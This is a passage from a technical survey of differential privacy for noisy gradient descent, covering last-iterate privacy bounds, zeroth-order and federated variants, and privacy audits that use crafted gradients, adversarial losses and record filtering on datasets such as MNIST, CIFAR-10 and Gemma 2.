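When δ is small compared with p, batch sampling relaxes the target from δ to about δ/p. With the paper's settings of D = 3, C = 2, η = 0.01, σ = 1 and p = 0.001, the limiting ε is about 3.7 at δ = 0.001, compared with 13.3 if every batch contained the record. At δ = 10⁻⁵ it is about 11. So this bound can fall below the diameter bound when batches are small and the noise is comparable in size to the domain. With full batches, p = 1 and the benefit disappears.

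The table compares the four results in the five-record example, with full batches and m = L = 1.

| Result | Condition on the loss | Batches covered | Privacy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chien and Li | Smooth or Hölder | Full, random fixed-size, shuffled | 0.273α |
| Liang and colleagues | Smooth | Random | 0.696α |
| Kong and Ribero | Smooth, small steps | Fixed order | 0.718α |
| *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge* | None | Poisson, random fixed-size | 0.98α, stated as (ε, δ) |

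Only Chien and Li's value is below the 0.5α of the diameter bound.

A small change to the last method shows that the true leakage vanishes as the dataset grows. When ε is 0, δ is the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two runs give to any event. With full batches, each step multiplies this distance by at most θ₀, and the replaced record adds at most the distance between two Gaussians whose centres are s apart. In the five-record example, θ₀ is 0.516 and the replaced record adds at most 0.032 per step. The total variation distance therefore never exceeds 0.032/(1 − 0.516) = 0.066, for any clipped loss and any number of steps.

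An attacker choosing between two equally likely datasets is then right at most 53.3% of the time. This limit on the distance shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, unlike the non-convex plateaus. It doesn't give an acceptable (ε, δ) guarantee by itself, because a δ of 0.066 is far too large. It also needs a lot of noise. If D + 2ηC is ten times σ, θ₀ is within a millionth of 1 and the limit is useless for most datasets.

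The same paper studies a version that shrinks the weights at every step instead of projecting them. The proof compares this version with a projected run whose domain is large enough to contain the weights with high probability, and adds to δ the probability that the weights leave the domain. This probability accumulates over the steps, and the paper could not show that the resulting bound converges.

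### Zeroth-order and federated training

*Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) extends the argument to training that estimates gradients from loss values alone. This uses less memory than ordinary DP-SGD, and other researchers have used it to fine-tune language models with more than 60 billion weights. Each step moves the weights along K random directions out of d, so it can stretch only the part of the distance that lies in those directions.

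This weaker expansion holds only with high probability for a given pair of points, but the shifted-divergence lemma needs a factor that holds for every pair. The proof instead constructs a third run that starts with one of the two runs and gradually moves to the other. An unusual set of directions can prevent them from meeting, and the proof counts the probability of this as part of δ. Most of the noise is added along the K directions, where it hides the replaced record, and a smaller amount is added to every coordinate to hide the old distance.

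With c = 1 + ηL/K for a non-convex loss, the square of the expansion factor is

1 + (c² − 1)K/d + ϑ(1 + c²)K/d,

where ϑ is a safety margin for unusual directions. A larger margin makes failure less likely but increases the expansion. Even for a convex loss, where c = 1, the factor is slightly above 1. The theorem assumes smooth losses with bounded slopes, and its non-convex bound has to be computed numerically. The closed formula, with its benefit from extra directions, requires strong convexity.

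*Differential Privacy as a Perk* (Liang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to federated learning over radio. Many devices transmit their model updates at the same time, the signals add up in the air, and the radio channel's noise serves as the privacy noise. Adjacency means adding or removing all of one user's data. The attacker is an outsider who sees only the final model, so the guarantee doesn't cover a curious participant, who receives the current model in every round.

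Their bound is the smaller of a sum that grows with the number of rounds and a constant. When each device takes Q local steps per round, the expansion factor is (1 + ηL)^Q under their choice of transmission power. Written in terms of the noise σ on the global weights, the constant is at least

α(1 + ηL)^(2Q) D²/(2σ²).

It therefore always exceeds the diameter bound. With ηL = 0.1 and five local steps, it is at least 2.6 times as large. The proof also assumes that the weights stay in a domain of diameter D, but the algorithm as listed never projects them back into it. Gaussian channel noise can move the weights arbitrarily far, so only the bound that grows with the number of rounds applies to a system without projection.

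## What attacks show about the true leakage

Every bound so far is an upper limit on the privacy loss, whereas an audit gives a lower limit. A researcher attacks the training algorithm, counts how often the attack succeeds, and calculates the smallest ε that would allow that success rate. If this ε reaches the composition bound, no proof can improve on composition against that kind of attacker. If it is smaller, either the bound is loose or the attack is weak.

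### From error rates to a lower limit

The auditor chooses a dataset and a target record, then trains many models with the record and many without it. Each model gets a score, such as its loss on the target record, and the auditor guesses from the score whether the training data included the record. Suppose this method detects the record in 60% of the models trained with it and raises a false alarm for 3% of the others. Differential privacy requires 0.6 ≤ e^ε · 0.03 + δ, so

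ε ≥ log((0.6 − δ)/0.03) ≈ 3.0.

Both rates are estimates, so auditors replace them with cautious limits, usually at 95% confidence. Even if an attack makes no errors on 200 models of each kind, the false-alarm rate could still be 1.5%, and the audit can only show that ε is at least 4.2.

Auditors often get past this restriction by assuming that the scores behave like two Gaussians with the same standard deviation. One pair of error rates then fixes the distance between the centres,

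μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − false-alarm rate) − Φ⁻¹(miss rate),

and the exact formula for two Gaussians converts μ to ε. In the example above, μ is 2.1 and ε is 10.8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, more than three times the direct value. The errorless attack on 200 models of each kind would now give an ε of 27. The assumption is correct for the worst-case transcript of full-batch training. Modi and colleagues give counterexamples for random batches and for hidden intermediate results, where it is only an approximation.

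Modi and colleagues criticise a second shortcut. Many auditors pick the threshold that gives the highest ε and report the ε from the same models, which counts some chance variation as leakage. When Modi and colleagues chose the threshold on separate models, their estimates often fell by a factor of 3 to 10. Several of the audits below use both shortcuts, so their results are estimates, not strict lower limits.

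Audits also differ in whether the attacker sees the transcript or only the last iterate, and in whether the attacker chooses the target record or has the stronger power to choose the gradient it contributes at each step. Standard accounting covers an attacker who sees the transcript and can choose any gradient up to the clipping norm. Composition is essentially exact against that attacker, as the averaging attack on the transcript suggested. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023) nearly matched the proven ε on ordinary datasets with only two training runs, and found bugs in private training code that earlier audits had missed.

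### A loss that stores the transcript in one weight

*It's Our Loss* (Annamalai, 2024) constructs a non-convex loss for which hiding the earlier weights gives no protection. The model has a single weight. One dataset contains ten billion zeros, and the other adds a single 1.

At the first step, each record's gradient is its own value, so the weight becomes noise, shifted by 1 if the batch included the extra record. At each later step, the gradient function rounds the weight to the nearest ten to recover a stored total, treats the remainder as the latest noisy measurement, and computes the log-likelihood ratio of that measurement with and without the extra record. The update adds this log ratio to the total and erases the measurement, and the step's noise provides the next one.

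The total is stored at 1,000 times its value, so ordinary noise can't corrupt it. Clipping doesn't prevent updates this large, because the batch contains at least a hundred million records and each contributes a tiny, equal share. After the last step, the weight contains the sum of the log ratios up to rounding, and an attacker with the transcript would use only that sum.

Annamalai trained 5,000 models on each dataset and repeated the audit five times, with 100 steps at a sampling rate of 0.1 and 1,024 steps at 0.01. For theoretical ε values of 1, 2, 4 and 10, the measured values matched the theoretical ones to within the spread of the repeats. Some were slightly higher than the theoretical value because Annamalai did not correct the error rates for chance.

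This doesn't contradict the convergent bounds for non-convex losses, because Annamalai's algorithm has no projection and its loss doesn't meet the conditions of Chien and Li's theorem. The theorem requires the loss to be smooth or to have a Hölder continuous gradient, but rounding makes the gradient jump. For example, the recovered total changes from 0 to 10 when the weight passes 5.

If the trainer projected the weight onto an interval, the bounds that need only clipping and projection would apply, but they would be too large to be useful. Storing totals between −10 and 10 takes an interval of length 20,000, which gives a diameter bound of 200 million α when the noise has standard deviation 1. If training continued long enough, the total would outgrow any fixed interval and the construction would fail. The example therefore rules out a better bound that holds for every loss on an unbounded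 domain, but it is compatible with a plateau on a bounded one.

Steinke and colleagues give a similar counterexample with many weights. At every step, an unclipped regulariser moves each weight's value to the next coordinate and multiplies it by a large constant, so the final weights contain a separate record of each earlier step. This counterexample also requires weights that can grow without limit.

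### Crafted gradients in real networks

Cebere, Bellet and Papernot (2024), in *Tighter Privacy Auditing of DP-SGD in the Hidden State Threat Model*, audited ordinary networks with an attacker who sees only the last iterate but chooses the target's gradients. Before training, the attacker sets each of these gradients to have length C and point along the same coordinate. After training, the attacker checks how far the corresponding weight has moved from its starting value.

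Cebere and colleagues trained two image classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 250 steps, with 5,000 models per experiment. When the attacker inserted the crafted gradient at every step, the measured ε matched the composition bound. In a network with many weights, the other records' gradients have little effect on the chosen weight, so the result resembles the earlier example with linear losses. In a network with only 68 weights, the measured ε fell short of the bound when the weight was chosen at random. To get a tight result, the attacker had to simulate the training first and pick the weight that moved least.

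The audit found less leakage than the composition bound allows when the crafted gradient entered only every fifth or every 25th step. Training was longer in these cases, so the gradient still entered 250 times and the composition bound stayed the same. But the final weight now contained the noise of 1,250 or 6,250 steps, which divides the signal-to-noise ratio by √5 or by 5 unless something else preserves the shift caused by the crafted gradient. The composition bound does not account for this extra noise, because the other records' gradients might preserve that shift.

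Cebere and colleagues also let the attacker design the loss as well as the gradient. The attacker inserted the crafted gradient only at the first step. After that, the other records pushed the model's single weight further up if it was above a threshold and further down if it was below. When the batch was large compared with the noise, the measured ε was the same after 25 steps as after one. With small batches and more noise, the measured ε fell at first and then levelled off above zero.

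For convex losses, the privacy loss from a single use fades towards zero as training continues. It doesn't fade in this example because the weight can drift without limit in either direction, and the two groups of outcomes eventually stop mixing. On a bounded domain, the noise would keep moving some runs across the threshold, and the effect of the first step would fade, though perhaps extremely slowly. Cebere and colleagues consider bounded domains and strong weight decay unrealistic for large networks.

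A crafted gradient may not correspond to any real record. But Cebere and colleagues point to 2024 work by Feng and Tramèr in which a sabotaged pre-trained model makes a chosen input produce gradients close to crafted ones throughout training.

### Attacks with an ordinary record

In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) let the attacker do only three things: choose the starting weights, insert a record, usually a blank image, and measure the final model's loss on that record. The proofs of DP-SGD's privacy hold even when the attacker chooses the starting weights. Annamalai and De Cristofaro pre-trained the network on similar data so that the other records would have small gradients and the inserted one would stand out. On the MNIST digits, pre-training halved the average length of the clipped gradients at the first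 step.

All the runs used full batches and had a proven ε of 10. The table shows the average ε over five audits, each with 100 models of each kind.

| Dataset | Random starting weights | Chosen starting weights | Chosen weights, 1,000 records |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.41 | 6.48 | 7.21 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 4.96 | 6.95 |

The first two columns have the same proven guarantee, so the large difference between them shows how much an audit can miss. However, an audit with 100 models of each kind can't directly demonstrate an ε above about 3.5, so the higher values depend on the Gaussian assumption. At a proven ε of 1, the same audits measured 0.08 on MNIST and nothing on CIFAR-10.

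The audit came closest to the proven value when DP-SGD trained only the last layer of a pre-trained network. The paper reports an ε of 8.30 for this case in its introduction and 9.33 in its results. Training only the last layer is logistic regression, so the loss is convex. But the algorithm doesn't project the weights, so the plateau for convex losses on a bounded domain doesn't apply.

### An estimate based on linear losses

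The audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro used full batches, for which hiding the weights makes no difference if the losses are linear. With random batches it does make a difference. Steinke and colleagues propose using the linear case to estimate the leakage of a real network's last iterate. In units of the clipping norm, with z as the noise multiplier and Binomial(T, q) as the number of batches that include the target record, the attacker has to distinguish

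N(0, z²T) from Binomial(T, q) + N(0, z²T).

Software can calculate the exact ε for this pair. For a network, that value is only an estimate, but as in the linear case, the strongest known attacks on the last iterate use gradients that stay constant and don't interact with the other records. When Steinke and colleagues trained with one constant gradient and set all the others to zero, the measured ε came close to the estimate, except in very short runs.

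They then audited an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10 and Gemma 2, a language model they fine-tuned on a dataset of conversations. For Gemma 2, the target records contained tokens that do not appear in the conversations.

| Model | Batch size | ε, composition | ε, linear estimate | ε, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 4,096 | 8 | 6.3 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 classifier | 512 | 12 | 7.0 | 1.8 |
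| CIFAR-10 classifier | 256 | 14 | 6.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 2,048 | 8 | 6.0 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 1,024 | 14 | 6.1 | 2.1 |
| Gemma 2 | 512 | 26 | 6.0 | 2.0 |

Smaller batches greatly increase the composition bound but change neither the linear estimate nor the measured leakage by much. The models performed about equally well at every batch size. With small batches, an attacker who has the transcript can look for the few steps in which the record stands out from the noise. The last iterate contains only the sum of all the steps, so noise from the other steps hides the record's contribution to those few.

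The effect could be very large for VaultGemma. By the earlier estimate of its dataset size, training used each sequence about four times, and the noise from 100,000 steps adds up to 194 clipping norms. If the step size were constant, the linear estimate of ε would be about 0.1, compared with the proven bound of 2.0.

The true ε can exceed the linear estimate. Besides the counterexample that stores every step, Steinke and colleagues found small violations with an ordinary quadratic regulariser. In one three-step example, the estimate is 2.22 but the true ε is at least 2.27. In the other settings they tested, the true ε was never more than about 3% above the estimate.

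### The same proof with almost no measured leakage

According to Modi and colleagues, earlier audits came within about 30% of the proven ε in a broad range of settings. Annamalai and De Cristofaro's results for attackers who have only the last iterate and a real record fit this for 1,000 MNIST or CIFAR-10 records and for last-layer training, but not for the full datasets. Modi and colleagues' own audits of DP-SGD gave lower values. They then changed the algorithm in a way that removed most of the measured leakage but left the proven ε unchanged.

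After each pass through the data, their version of DP-SGD scores every record by the largest coordinate of its gradient and permanently drops the five highest-scoring records in each class. Over 100 passes this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10. The filter doesn't weaken the guarantee, because each score depends only on the record itself and on weights that are already private. If two datasets differ by one extra record, they still differ by at most one record after filtering, so the composition lemma applies as before. The remaining difference is either the extra record or, if the filter drops that record, one that it drops only from the smaller dataset.

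The table shows the measured ε when the proven ε is 10, with 200 models of each kind. The ClipBKD attack places the target record in the direction where the dataset varies least.

| Target record | Dataset | DP-SGD | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank image | MNIST | 3.71 | 0 |
| ClipBKD | MNIST | 3.46 | 0 |
| Mislabelled image | MNIST | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| ClipBKD | CIFAR-10 | 2.93 | 0 |

Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in all four cases. With 500 models of each kind, the values for the blank image were 4.01 and 0.09. These figures use both statistical shortcuts. Without them, the larger audit of plain DP-SGD gave an ε between 0.13 and 1.16, depending on how many models the researchers set aside to choose the threshold.

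Modi and colleagues leave open whether the filtered algorithm really leaks less than its bound allows or the audits are too weak to detect the leakage. For worst-case losses, the audits are certainly too weak. Suppose every record has the same linear loss and one dataset has one more record than the other. The filter drops the same number of records from both, so the larger dataset always contributes one more gradient. With full batches and no projection, the last iterate then leaks the full composition total, with or without the filter.

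For real networks the evidence is mixed. Modi and colleagues tried to design an image that would evade the filter, but the filter dropped even the best versions by about the 17th of 100 passes on average. Attackers who could choose the gradients did much better. In one attack, 500 crafted gradients cancel 600 slightly smaller ones that point the opposite way. The filter removes the first group and exposes the second, which raises the measured ε from 4.43 to 27.26, about the highest value measurable with 200 models of each kind. This ε measures the leakage of the whole group, so it doesn't violate the proven ε of 10 for a single record. Modi and colleagues could not reproduce this attack with real inputs.

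### Typical records and unusual ones

The filter works against these audits because their target records are outliers. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) separately proves upper bounds on leakage for individual records in a given dataset. Each bound covers only that dataset with and without one particular record, not every pair of adjacent datasets.

For each step, Thudi and colleagues measure how much the updates from different random batches vary. If many batches without the record would have produced almost the same update, an attacker learns little from the update of a batch that contains it. They also replace the worst-case composition lemma with one that averages each step's privacy loss over the weights that training is likely to reach. They estimate these averages by training several times.

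On common benchmark datasets, many records had a much smaller ε than the worst-case guarantee, some by more than a factor of ten. Correctly classified records generally had a smaller ε than misclassified ones. This analysis adds up the losses of all the steps, so the worst-case composition bound can be loose for a typical record even when the attacker sees the weights from every step.

Modi and colleagues observed a similar difference in an audit of coloured MNIST digits, where each class had a common colour and a rare one. The measured ε was 1.1 for a target record with the rare colour and 0.04 for one with the common colour. When 5% of each class had the rare colour, their filter also removed more than a fifth of the rare-coloured digits but less than 1% of the others.

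A developer can't simply publish the smaller values as the model's guarantee, because they depend on the private dataset and don't hold for a record if an attacker can change the data around it. An average over typical records would also hide the risk to people with unusual records, who most need the guarantee.

### How loose composition is for a released network

For a network trained with full batches, the composition bound may be close to the true leakage. Attacks with crafted gradients reached the bound even when the weights were hidden. Attacks with a real record and chosen starting weights measured half to three-quarters of the bound on fully trained networks. In Steinke and colleagues' tests with small random batches, the proven ε was 4 to 13 times the measured ε. Weak attacks may explain part of this gap, since the linear estimate is about three to four times the measured leakage.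 But no theorem for ordinary networks justifies reporting an ε of 6 instead of 26.

Any such theorem would also require the developer to keep the earlier weights hidden, and several common practices reveal them, most obviously publishing checkpoints. If the trainer in the convex five-record example published the weights every 50 steps, each stretch would start from weights the attacker knows and would add 0.16α to the bound by composition. After 1,000 steps the total would be 3.2α, the same as with the full transcript, so the plateau of 0.16α would no longer help. The same problem arises if a developer releases a model, continues training it on the same records, and releases it again.

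Federated learning also reveals the earlier weights to its participants. They compute their own updates, so a dishonest one can also submit crafted gradients.

Some developers release an average of the weights from many steps, or compare checkpoints and release the best one. A bound proved only for the last iterate doesn't cover either one, but the composition bound does, because both releases are functions of the transcript.
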